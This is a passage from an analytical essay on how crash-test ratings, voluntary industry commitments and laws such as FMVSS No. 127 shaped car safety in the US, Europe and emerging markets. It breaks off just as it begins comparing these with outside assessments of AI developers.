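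Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 of a model each year without an award and 111,000 with it, and earns $2,000 on each car before paying for extra safety equipment. The award brings in another $22 million. The maker must put the equipment in all 111,000 cars, so it profits from the award only if the equipment costs less than about $198 per car. By NHTSA's 2007 estimates, adding ESC to a car with antilock brakes would fall below that limit, at $111, but a set of side airbags would exceed it, at $243. Most of the extra buyers would otherwise have bought a competing model, so a maker whose rivals have already won the award may need it just to keep its customers.

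There is good evidence that carmakers design for the tests. When IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012, the average grade was about "marginal". Liu and colleagues note that manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 models, and that three-quarters of these earned a good grade by 2016. They also found that, by 2015, many cars fell just inside the limits for the best side-test grade on two measurements: how far the pillar between the doors moved inwards and how far the dummy's ribs bent. Stronger steel or cheaper airbags would improve the readings in general, but there is no obvious reason they would bunch the results at IIHS's limits.

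A bad grade may take years to have this effect. Liu and colleagues found that a model without an award had about a 14 percent chance of gaining one in a year when it had a major redesign, and about a 3 percent chance in other years. Major redesigns happen only about every five years, so the sales lost just after a bad result matter less than the sales executives expect to lose if the next version also does badly.

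Executives and engineers may also want good ratings out of pride. Renault made safety a priority after a disappointing crash-test result, and Volvo set a goal that by 2020 nobody would be killed or seriously injured in one of its new cars. But pride is hard to separate from profit as a motive, especially at Volvo, which has long used safety to sell its cars.

Regulators can also make a poor result costly by making the test a legal requirement. GAO partly credited federal crash tests for lower injury readings and smaller differences between models, but it considered compliance tests and ratings together, so its finding doesn't show how much carmakers feared bad publicity and how much they feared the law. The 2003 commitment on side protection doesn't show this either, because it came before IIHS's side-crash ratings for ordinary cars.

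Of these channels, the evidence is strongest for sales to buyers who see an advertised award. Duong and Scott's estimate addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, that award winners are better cars, and the gain is large enough to pay for some safety equipment. Fleet rules may put more pressure on a carmaker for each car sold, but without a count of the cars they covered, their total effect is a guess.

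## What makes a rating lose its force?

An award raises a model's sales only while some of its competitors lack it. Once they all have it, buyers can't use it to choose between them, and a carmaker that improves its car further gets no credit. Successful rating programs tend to reach this point, because each car that earns the top grade makes that grade less useful for comparing cars.

### When most cars are at the top

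In the first quarter of 2016, five-star cars made up 73 percent of new-car sales in the European Union and four-star cars another 17 percent, according to slides by Euro NCAP (2016). The American stars were just as crowded. For *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, the news site Motherboard counted 353 vehicles of model year 2020 that NHTSA had crash-tested. Five stars went to 73 percent of them, and all the others had four except the Ford Transit van. (The matching percentages are a coincidence, since one covers cars sold and the other covers versions tested.)

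A larger share of vehicles, 93 percent of 2012–14 models, earned the top grade of "good" in IIHS's side test. If a buyer picked two of those models at random, the chance that at least one lacked the top grade was 1 − 0.93 × 0.93, or about 14 percent. In the other 86 percent of pairs, both vehicles had the same grade, so it didn't help the buyer choose between them.

Jack Gillis, who wrote NHTSA's first guide for car buyers, calls the inflation of star ratings "starflation" in his article for the Consumer Federation of America. Joan Claybrook told Motherboard that differences between cars no longer appear in the data because the standard is so low. But Gillis uses NHTSA's crash data to score cars from 1 to 10 in *The Car Book*, so the results must still vary.

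Motherboard's article suggests that NHTSA grade on a curve, so that only a tenth of cars could be in the top group. That would spread out the grades without new crash tests, but some of the spread would be due to chance, because identical cars can get quite different head injury scores. Kahane also did not show that exceptionally good readings meant better protection than average ones. A harder crash test is a better remedy, because it can expose weaknesses that the old one missed.

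If a program's requirements keep rising and carmakers keep meeting them, most cars can have five stars while the rating is still changing how cars are built. By 2016 Euro NCAP's overall rating drew on 18 tests. In its slides comparing the standard equipment of the 2009 and 2016 Toyota Prius, the later car adds automatic braking, including for pedestrians, a lane-departure alert with steering control, speed assistance and better rear seat belts. The American stars were different because NHTSA had not substantially upgraded them since model year 2011.

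### Raising the requirements

Euro NCAP announces harder requirements before they take effect, as it did with the rising share of cars that needed ESC from 2009. Its ratings also expire after six years, so an old result loses its value even if the car stays on sale. The 2026 revision also deals with equipment that does well on a test track but annoys drivers, who get no protection from it if they switch it off. According to Semana's *Carros más seguros*, Euro NCAP now assesses driver-assistance systems in real driving too, after consumers complained about irritating warnings and intrusive interventions.

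IIHS took longer to replace its side test. In 2015, its researchers reported that many of the crashes still causing serious injuries in good-rated vehicles were more severe than the test. IIHS introduced a tougher one in 2021 (*Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*).

The new barrier weighs 4,200 pounds, close to the weight of a midsize SUV, and hits the car at 37 mph. The original weighed 3,300 pounds and travelled at 31 mph. The extra speed alone raises the impact energy by about 42 percent, and IIHS puts the combined increase from speed and weight at 82 percent. The new barrier also has a different front, which bends around the pillar between the doors much as a real SUV or pickup does. It can push the doors into the people inside even when the pillar holds.

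IIHS first ran the new test on 20 small SUVs, all of which had good ratings in the old one. Only the Mazda CX-5 earned another good rating. Nine SUVs were rated acceptable, eight were marginal, and the Honda HR-V and Mitsubishi Eclipse Cross were poor. In the HR-V, the pillar began to tear away from the frame, and the side crushed inward almost to the middle of the driver's seat. Of the 190 possible pairs of these models, 125 had different grades under the new test, compared with none under the old one.

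Carmakers had time to respond because IIHS kept using the old test for its awards until 2023. By 2026 both awards required a good side rating, and WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements* lists 63 winners, up from 48 at the same point in 2025. They include the HR-V, along with the Hyundai Tucson, Kia Sportage and Subaru Forester from the original 20. The CX-5 is not on the list, but it may have missed out because of its headlights or its performance in other crashes rather than its side protection.

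By 2016, no vehicle had earned less than a good rating in IIHS's oldest frontal test for more than four years. The institute now uses the test to check how well a car protects passengers in the second row. Nissan's Kicks, redesigned for model year 2025, was rated poor. Nissan then changed the rear seat belts without waiting for the next major redesign, and vehicles built after June 2026 earn a good rating (IIHS, 2026).

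### Protecting only the side that IIHS tested

The small overlap test, which involves only a quarter of the car's width, shows what can happen when a test is demanding but limited in scope. IIHS ran it only on the driver's side from 2012, and carmakers strengthened many vehicles in response. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the grades they would have earned.

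| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

Six of the seven did worse, but not all six had a weaker structure on the passenger's side. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but the car lost its good grade because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The CR-V's difference was small enough to be normal variation between tests.

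The other four had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side. In the RAV4, maximum intrusion was 13 inches greater than on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Rogue, it was 10 inches greater, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Engineers could see the difference between the two sides of both cars after removing the bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on one side, which wouldn't be visible.

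IIHS crashed the passenger's side of the RAV4 and CR-V in its older frontal test, which covers 40 percent of the car's width, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries that drive on the left already ran that crash on the right side of the car, but IIHS was the only body running the small overlap test, and it rated only the driver's side. In that test, the RAV4 protected the driver's side well but not the passenger's. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the comparison makes it hard to blame engineering difficulty alone for the weaker protection on the passenger's side.

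Carmakers had a partial excuse. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if this would let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver and many trips have no passenger. But the gap between the two sides still mattered, because more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the research, said many cars in the first group had better passenger airbags, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The airbags seemed designed for the new test and for an angled crash test that the government was considering for its own ratings. NHTSA did not include the angled test in the updates it adopted in 2024, so carmakers may have improved some cars for a test that was not introduced.

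FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that in another group of seven small SUVs, five were rated good on the passenger's side. The Ford Escape was rated poor. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) explains that Ford had reinforced only the driver's side for model year 2017. By then IIHS had made an acceptable passenger-side grade a condition of its higher award. According to IIHS, a car's small overlap rating is now the lower of its driver-side and passenger-side results, so strengthening one side no longer earns a good grade.

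### How the American stars stood still

NHTSA knew that its program needed updating long before it acted.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | NHTSA asks for comments on improving US NCAP |
| 2015 | NHTSA proposes an overhaul for 2018; Congress orders crash-avoidance information onto window stickers |
| November 2021 | Congress orders NHTSA to finish the work it proposed in 2015 |
| March 2022 | NHTSA publishes a new proposal |
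| November and December 2024 | NHTSA adopts pedestrian-protection and driver-assistance tests for model year 2026 |
| September 2025 | NHTSA postpones both to model year 2027 |
| September 2026 | NHTSA releases its first pedestrian-protection results |

The 2024 decisions added tests of automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. NHTSA also toughened its existing tests of automatic emergency braking. The car must stop short of a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes too. It fails if it touches the target in even one run.

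At first, few cars could pass every test. The Tesla Model Y was the first to pass all four of the added driver-assistance tests, according to CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA's New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026). NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle* that 102 models from 10 makers passed the pedestrian-protection tests, but it did not say how many failed. Its website has a category for models whose makers have not submitted results.

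The 2024 updates to NHTSA's rating program left the star ratings unchanged. A car gets a checkmark for each test it passes, and failing one does not lower its star rating. Consumer Reports was therefore too generous when it described the updates as the program's most significant step forward since its creation. Streetsblog NYC's *Feds take baby step towards maybe possibly improving the car safety rating* (2023) reports that NHTSA kept pedestrian protection out of the star ratings to speed up its adoption. The star ratings may not change soon, because in 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its updated overall ratings and window sticker by two years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*.

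The same proposal would drop two old tests that NHTSA believes have achieved their goals, according to TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test*. One is the rollover driving test that Congress ordered after the Firestone deaths. Retiring a test that nearly every car passes frees money for other tests. Carmakers may then stop paying attention to what the retired test measured, though for rollover the law on ESC should preserve much of the gain.

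The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, had asked for the 2025 delay, complaining that NHTSA had given makers less than a year's notice and had not published its pedestrian test procedures. NHTSA accepted both points but refused to wait until most vehicles could pass, because US NCAP is "a consumer information program, not a compliance program". That is sensible, since a test that nearly every car passes when it is introduced does little to help buyers compare cars.

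The Alliance also objected to the checkmarks, arguing that a pass mark gives makers no reason to keep improving. NHTSA replied that buyers could count how many tests each car passed, and that the share of vehicles meeting its standard for forward collision warning had risen from about 6 percent in 2011, when it added the feature, to 92 percent in 2023. With so many vehicles passing, the checkmark for collision warning has become as uninformative as a good rating in the old side test. The checkmarks may not have caused the increase, because IIHS also required front crash prevention for its awards during part of that time.

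The longer delay after 2015 has several explanations. NHTSA told Motherboard that it had received more than 300 comments on its plan, and that carmakers and safety advocates wanted more data on the benefits. Motherboard's article attributes the delay mostly to politics. The Obama administration ran out of time, and the agency had no permanent head during President Trump's first term. The program had eight full-time staff and a budget of about $10 million a year, which fell to $8 million in 2020.

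In *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, blames the way NHTSA runs the program. The group says the program is slow to respond to the market because it operates through the office that writes regulations, and that it has had no regular schedule for updates. The group wants dedicated staff and a review every three years.

Politics mattered between 2017 and 2020, but it does not explain why NHTSA took from 2013 to 2015 to produce a plan, or why it finished only in late 2024, after Congress had ordered it to act. The rulemaking process explains more of the delay, because the delay lasted through three presidencies. The carmakers' account also serves their interests. They ask for a faster program, yet they asked for the 2025 delay, and NHTSA (2026) gave them 30 more days to comment on a proposal to add automatic braking in reverse.

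Gillis wants NHTSA to crash cars at higher speeds and publish the highest speed at which each one passes. This would show differences between cars, but it would also favour those built for very rare crashes, which is already a complaint about the 35 mph test.

### People and cars outside the test

Even a demanding test covers only certain people in certain seats. In its side test, IIHS puts both of its small dummies on the side that the barrier hits, so a good rating does not measure the risk to people on the far side. Brumbelow and colleagues found that about a quarter of the people with serious injuries in good-rated vehicles had been on the far side. Some of them hit the interior on the struck side. Most of the rest were elderly and were injured by the centre console, dashboard or seat belt.

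US NCAP's frontal test puts no dummy in the back seat, and none of its crash tests use child dummies. Until model year 2027, it also did not assess how badly a car would injure a pedestrian it hit. From 2001 to 2021, pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by 51 percent, from 4,901 to 7,388, while deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell by 18 percent. Many things affect the number of pedestrian deaths, but throughout that period a carmaker could earn five stars from US NCAP without doing anything to protect pedestrians.

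Some cars have no rating. Unrated models made up 4 percent of EU sales in early 2016, or about 156,000 cars in three months. Adding tests can leave more models unrated, because each model then costs more to rate. The Alliance proposes letting makers report their own results for every part of US NCAP, with occasional audits by NHTSA. More models would have ratings, but the public would depend on the makers' honesty and on how often NHTSA checked.

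Saturation also makes ratings easier to misread. NHTSA's frontal and overall stars are comparable only between vehicles of the same class and similar weight. When almost everything in a showroom has four or five stars, a buyer can easily assume that a five-star small car and a five-star large pickup would protect them equally well if the two collided.

### Who can change the test

The programs differ a great deal in how long they take to act on a known weakness.

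| Change | Who decides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS passenger-side small overlap test | IIHS | About two years, from the 2016 research to the 2018 awards |
| IIHS harder side test | IIHS | About eight years, from the 2015 research to the 2023 awards |
| Euro NCAP's star requirements | Euro NCAP, whose members cannot include carmakers | Review every three years |
| US NCAP pedestrian-protection tests | NHTSA, after public comment | Nearly 11 years, from the 2015 proposal to the first results |

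IIHS can change a test without asking a government or a carmaker. This can work quickly, as it did in the passenger-side case, but the side test shows that it does not always. In both cases, IIHS looked for people whom cars with good ratings failed to protect, and then changed the test.

Euro NCAP works closely with carmakers and their suppliers. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told Motherboard that nobody can write a good test for new technology without knowing it "inside and out". Some safety advocates distrust this cooperation, given the industry's history, and it gives carmakers a chance to argue for easier tests. But carmakers have no vote, and regular reviews limit how long they can delay a change. In roughly the time NHTSA spent collecting and reviewing comments, Euro NCAP began testing automatic braking behind other cars, then extended the tests to pedestrians, cyclists,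 darkness and turns across traffic.

Carmakers also need enough notice to redesign their cars, which they do about every five years. NHTSA spent nine years deciding on its new tests and then gave makers less than one year to prepare. For most of that time, a firm that invested in pedestrian protection could not know whether this would ever improve its cars' American ratings.

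## Which safety features still needed a law?

For the first ten years of US NCAP, very few new American cars had frontal airbags. The ratings gave carmakers little reason to fit them. NHTSA's dummies wore seat belts, so the test didn't measure how an airbag protects an unbelted person, and carmakers could improve the dummy readings more cheaply with better belts and steering columns.

### Frontal airbags in the United States

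The government and carmakers spent much of that decade fighting over a law on airbags and self-fastening belts. President Reagan's first Secretary of Transportation rescinded the 1977 rule, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found his decision "arbitrary and capricious". His successor, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule in July 1984. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004) trace what carmakers did next in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*.

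Dole's rule allowed carmakers to use airbags, automatic belts or any other system that protected people without their having to do anything. To encourage airbags, she counted each car that had them as one and a half cars towards the maker's quota. A firm that built a million cars and had to equip 40 percent of them could fit automatic belts to 400,000 or airbags to about 267,000. She also promised to drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population made belt use compulsory by April 1989.

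| Model year | What the law required | New cars with airbags |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | No automatic restraint | About 10,000 from General Motors |
| 1984 | No automatic restraint | An option from Mercedes-Benz |
| 1989 | Airbags or another automatic restraint in 40% of cars | Just over 400,000 from the three Detroit makers |
| 1990 | The same in all cars | Nearly 2 million from Detroit, a third of domestic makers' cars; 6% of Japanese cars |
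| 1992 | The same in all cars | 49.5% of American cars; 54% of Japanese cars |
| 1997 | Driver and passenger airbags in 95% of cars | At least 95%, by law |
| 1998 | Driver and passenger airbags in all cars | All, by law |

If 2 million was a third of Detroit's cars in 1990, then 400,000 was probably about 7 percent of them the year before.

On 18 December 1991, President Bush signed the act that required airbags. Model year 1992 cars were already on sale, and about half had at least one. Abeles and colleagues think the market had nearly settled the matter by then, but the change was hardly voluntary. The 1984 rule required every car from model year 1990 to have some kind of automatic restraint, so carmakers could not save money by installing nothing. The cheaper alternative to an airbag was an automatic belt that many people found awkward, and some buyers may have wanted airbags mainly to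 avoid those belts.

Dole had predicted that competition, fear of lawsuits and pride would stop carmakers from choosing the cheaper option. In 1990 most Japanese makers chose it for all but their luxury models. Chrysler and Ford led Detroit towards airbags, perhaps to set their cars apart from Japanese ones, but by 1992 the Japanese makers had overtaken both companies in fitting them. Buyers had also become more interested in safety. In surveys from the 1980s, fewer than a tenth called it the most important thing about a car, compared with about a third in the late 1990s, though different firms ran the two sets of surveys.

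The 1991 act probably mattered most for front passengers. Dole's rule had not specifically required passenger airbags, and Abeles and colleagues report that carmakers added them especially quickly once the act did. Light trucks had a later deadline, September 1998. Even after the deadlines, airbags took years to spread through the vehicles on the road. By 2003 about 55 percent of American cars and light trucks had both front airbags, and another 21 million vehicles had one for the driver only.

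### Pedestrian protection in Europe

Carmakers in Europe were much slower to protect pedestrians than to add airbags, which protect the buyer, even though Euro NCAP had tested pedestrian protection since 1997.

By the mid-1990s the European Experimental Vehicles Committee (EEVC), a group of national research laboratories, had developed tests of the harm a car's front would do to a pedestrian. In 2002 the European Commission and ACEA, the carmakers' association, reached a voluntary agreement on pedestrian protection that omitted these tests. In *The European New Car Assessment Programme*, van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) complain that this left Euro NCAP to deal with an industry unwilling to spend money on safer fronts. Several of them ran Euro NCAP or worked for its members, so they had reason to think poorly of an agreement that left out the tests they used.

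Euro NCAP's ratings suggest that pedestrian protection improved slowly. Euro NCAP revised its pedestrian tests in 2002 to encourage improvement, but scores rose only moderately. In 2005 the Citroën C6 became the first car to earn four stars for pedestrian protection. When its sensors detected that it had hit someone, the bonnet rose to give more protection. Few other makers copied this design. In 2008, new cars still earned only 36 percent of the pedestrian points on average.

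In 2009, Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of its overall star rating, and the European Union adopted Regulation 78/2009 on the subject. Van Ratingen and colleagues say that pop-up bonnets and similar designs remained uncommon until then, but they don't separate the effect of the rating from that of the law. Brands still differed after both changes. ETSC, which campaigns for stricter rules, studied cars that Euro NCAP rated between 2010 and 2013 and found that Dacia, Land Rover and Jeep still did badly on pedestrian protection (*Europe’s car safety framework needs ‘overhaul’*, 2016).

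Ratings can persuade buyers to pay for features that protect the people inside the car, but only generous buyers will pay for features that protect strangers. Suppose a stronger door and a softer bonnet each add €100 to the price of a car, and each prevents injuries worth €150 over the car's life. A buyer who learns this from a rating gains €50 by paying for the door, because it protects the people inside. The same buyer loses €100 by paying for the bonnet, because all the benefit goes to strangers.

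The buyer's own family also walks along roads, but their safety depends on the bonnets of other people's cars. Everyone in this example would be better off if all cars had the softer bonnet, but no buyer gains by being the only one to pay for it. A law solves this by making everyone pay, and an overall rating can partly solve it too. If a car needs a decent pedestrian score to get five stars, a buyer who wants five stars for selfish reasons has to pay for the softer bonnet as well. That is probably why a combined rating could do more for pedestrians than the separate stars that Euro NCAP had published for twelve years.

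### The promise to fit automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the best American case for a voluntary commitment. In March 2016, IIHS and NHTSA announced that 20 carmakers, with more than 99 percent of the market, would make AEB standard on nearly all light vehicles. The target was 95 percent of vehicles up to 8,500 pounds in the production year beginning in September 2022, and 95 percent of those up to 10,000 pounds three years later.

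Progress was uneven at first. In the year to August 2020, ten makers equipped more than 95 percent of their vehicles with automatic emergency braking, but five equipped fewer than half (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Stellantis, which makes Jeeps and Chryslers, went from 43 percent in 2021 to more than 95 percent in 2022 (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022). By their own reports, the last five makers reached the target just in time (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

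| Maker | Year to August 2022 | Year to August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 73% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% | 99% |
| Maserati | 71% | 96% |
| Porsche | 70% | 96% |
| Kia | 94% | 100% |

The timing is good evidence that the deadline had an effect. Four makers that had been at about 70 to 75 percent all passed 95 percent in the year the commitment fell due. NHTSA had included AEB in US NCAP since model year 2018, and IIHS had its own test, but neither explains why all four makers made the jump that year. An executive who had publicly promised to meet a deadline would have had an obvious reason to avoid being the one who missed it.

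It was easier to get every company past 95 percent because the systems only had to meet a low standard. The brakes had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph passed, even though it still hit the target. Slowing that much is useful because it leaves the car with only 36 percent of its original kinetic energy, but NHTSA points out that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph. The companies also vouched for their own systems' performance.

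In model year 2022, about 90 percent of new light vehicles had AEB, but only about 65 percent met the US NCAP tests for it. Roughly a quarter of new vehicles were therefore counted as having AEB even though their systems fell short of the government's ratings tests.

Makers could also meet the target without equipping their heaviest vehicles, such as large pickups and vans. A firm that builds 950,000 lighter vehicles with AEB and 50,000 heavy ones without it has equipped exactly 95 percent. In 2023, IIHS published figures for the makers of vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. General Motors had already met the overall target by then, despite equipping almost none of its vehicles in that range. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) updates the record.

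| Maker | Heavier vehicles with AEB, 2023 | Reported by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 100% | 100% |
| Nissan | 100% | 100% |
| Ford | 78% | No figure |
| Stellantis | 47% | 100% |
| General Motors | 6% | No figure |

All the carmakers have now kept their promise. Ford and General Motors may have equipped most of their heavier vehicles since 2023, but the promise didn't require it.

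### A stricter rule with a moving deadline

Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB in November 2021, before the commitment fell due. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set out the rule, FMVSS No. 127. It covers every new vehicle up to 10,000 pounds from September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The vehicle must avoid touching a vehicle ahead of it at up to 62 mph, not just slow down. It must also brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

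NHTSA argued that ratings would not bring safety features to every car, because only about 70 percent of vehicles had ESC or rear-view cameras while those features were part of US NCAP. This is a weak argument. ESC's share was still rising quickly when the law came in, and the star ratings never counted ESC. AEB had already reached 90 percent without a law. NHTSA's stronger argument was that neither the ratings nor the promise ensured that the systems worked well enough to prevent serious injuries.

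It also doubted that experience with other features would apply to pedestrian braking, because this protects people outside the vehicle. The market has done better than that doubt suggests. By late 2023 most new vehicles with AEB could detect pedestrians, according to Consumer Reports, and IIHS had required pedestrian braking for its awards for several years. A car that already has cameras, radar and automatic brakes for its owner's benefit probably needs little extra hardware to stop for someone on foot. Stopping for pedestrians is harder in the dark, when about 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen, and IIHS only began to require a night-time test for its higher award in 2023.

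Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, and in November 2024 the agency made only minor changes. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that the court paused the case that February, after the new administration asked for time to review the rule and the carmakers did not object.

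NHTSA announced the outcome of that review on 24 November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, NHTSA has only proposed the extension, which would move the main deadline to September 2031, and is taking comments before it decides. The legal deadline remains September 2029 until NHTSA issues a final decision. The lawsuit is still pending.

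The agency says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, model year 2025 vehicles did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. In 2024 the agency had partly based the rule on 2019 and 2020 models that repeatedly stopped in time, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. These findings can both be true because the rule requires every vehicle to pass every test, and many vehicles can't pass some of them. If a maker can't certify a model, it can't sell it, and Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that this might happen.

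Carmakers also say that the rule would make cars brake unpredictably. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking, which is reasonable to check before a rule applies to everyone. Cost is a poorer reason for delay. NHTSA earlier estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year and have net benefits of $5.82 to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lives, according to Reuters (Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). With sales of 15 million vehicles a year, the cost is about $24 per vehicle. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extra two years "an unnecessary delay".

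### Cheap cars and poorer countries

Cheap cars tend to get safety equipment last, even in rich countries. ETSC found that only about half of the new cars sold in Europe in 2013 had earned five stars in the previous few years, although some of the rest had not been tested recently. The Dacia Duster, a popular low-priced SUV, earned three. Price doesn't fully explain the difference in ratings, since the Ford Fiesta and Toyota Yaris, both small cars, had five.

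The gap is much wider between rich and poor countries. Global NCAP, which helps set up rating programs outside the rich world, has crash-tested best-selling cars from major emerging markets and given some of them no stars. Its secretary general, David Ward, wrote about these results for the twentieth anniversary of Europe's crash-test laws (Ward, in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*). He says the bodies of the worst cars collapse as badly as that of a 1998 Fiesta, which Global NCAP had just crashed into a modern one. He accuses some international carmakers of knowingly selling new models that would fail tests Europe had applied for two decades.

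These makers knew how to build stronger cars because they already sold them in Europe. They may have thought that buyers with less money would not pay for the difference, or that few would hear about it. Good ratings in one country did not automatically improve the cars sold in another. Euro NCAP's rule about the worst-equipped version of a model does not apply where the maker sells a different model, or where Euro NCAP doesn't operate.

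Whether ratings or laws came first is less clear in India and Latin America. By 2018, Brazil and India had applied the United Nations version of Europe's frontal crash test, and Mexico was due to follow in 2019. Ward says the ratings encouraged governments and carmakers to act, but he was judging his own organisation's work, and he doesn't give the dates that would show whether a bad rating came before each law. He reports that zero-star cars were still on sale after the ratings and some of the laws were introduced. But a new law usually exempts existing models for a few years, so these laws may not yet have had their full effect.

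Global NCAP also commissioned a British forecast, which estimated in 2015 that four Latin American countries could prevent more than 440,000 deaths and injuries by 2030. The forecast assumed that the countries would fully apply the UN standards and support the regional rating program, so it doesn't show how much either measure would achieve alone.

### Do ratings and promises help a law or delay it?

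Ratings helped most clearly with Europe's crash-test laws. In the early 1990s, European law required only one crash test, into a solid wall at 50 km/h, which checked only how far the steering wheel moved. The law required no side test and no dummy to measure injuries. The EEVC proposed better tests in 1993 and 1994. In the frontal test, 40 percent of the car's front would hit a barrier that crumples like another car.

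According to Ward, the Commission gave way to lobbying by ACEA. Its draft of December 1994 replaced the offset crash with an angled-barrier test that most cars could easily pass. The draft also lowered the barrier in the side test from 300 to 260 millimetres above the ground, so that it would hit the car's stiff sill. The Commission admitted that no experiments supported this change. It wanted more research before it adopted the tougher tests.

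But IIHS and the Australian rating program were already using the offset crash in 1995, and at a higher speed, which made it difficult to argue that the test wasn't ready. ETSC, European consumer groups and the FIA campaigned for the original tests, and Gerhard Berger, a Formula One driver, spoke in support at a European Parliament hearing. In June 1996 the Parliament voted unanimously to restore the tests. They applied to new models from October 1998 and to all new cars from 2003.

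Euro NCAP had meanwhile started from the same tests, but ran the frontal one at 64 km/h instead of the 56 km/h the EEVC had proposed for the law, which gives a car about 31 percent more kinetic energy. The law set a minimum using a test that raters had shown to be workable, and the ratings rewarded carmakers for exceeding it. Ward is an advocate, but van Ratingen and colleagues also say that the law and the ratings came from the same research. Similarly, NHTSA based the AEB rule's tests for braking behind other vehicles on the ones it had used for US NCAP.

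ETSC, by contrast, argued in 2016 that Europe had relied too much on Euro NCAP and let its legal standards fall years out of date. This is plausible, because politicians may feel less pressure to act when most new cars already do well. NHTSA's administrator defended the AEB delay partly by saying that the technology was already standard on almost all light vehicles. But widespread use of a feature can also speed up a law. NHTSA gave carmakers less notice of its pole test because they were already installing side airbags.

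Voluntary commitments carry more risk than ratings, because the companies that must meet the target help to set it. The 2002 pedestrian agreement left out the best available tests, and a car could meet the 2016 commitment on automatic emergency braking (AEB) by braking from 25 to 15 mph. The evidence that commitments delay laws is much weaker than the evidence that they set weak targets, and it isn't clear that either of these delayed one. NHTSA proposed a tougher requirement five months after the 2003 commitment on side airbags, and Congress ordered the AEB rule while carmakers were still working towards their commitment.

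### What a law adds

A law can require a safety feature on models that a company could otherwise leave without it while still meeting a fleet-wide average. Under FMVSS No. 127, General Motors could not make up for a heavy pickup without automatic emergency braking (AEB) by fitting AEB to more small cars. A law can also require better performance from equipment that nearly every car already has, which is now the main purpose of the AEB rule.

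A law also makes equipment harder to take away. Abeles and colleagues describe how carmakers could offset the cost of an airbag by making other standard equipment optional, such as antilock brakes, which no law required at the time. Some makers later did the same with torso airbags. A company can do this whenever it changes its price list, but an agency must be able to justify withdrawing a rule in court, as the Reagan administration found in 1983.

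Legal requirements can also be repealed or delayed. From model year 1974, new American cars had to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt. Drivers hated it and disconnected it, and Congress soon abolished the requirement. The proposed AEB delay is milder, but it would still let carmakers sell weaker systems for two more years.

The strongest reason for a law is that many of the people a car can hurt had no part in choosing it. Passengers rarely pick the car they ride in. Used-car buyers can only choose among cars that other people ordered new, often without optional safety features. Pedestrians have no say in which vehicles they encounter, and in 2023 General Motors was building 94 percent of its heavy pickups and vans without automatic emergency braking.

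## Do public rankings and outside tests put the same pressure on AI developers?

Several outside organisations now assess AI developers. Like the founders of crash-test ratings, they hope publicity will lead companies to do more than the law requires. Some test a model, the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT, which is the closest to crashing a car. Others grade the company on its policies, research and public record, which is more like rating a carmaker on its engineering department and stated commitments.

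### Testing a model

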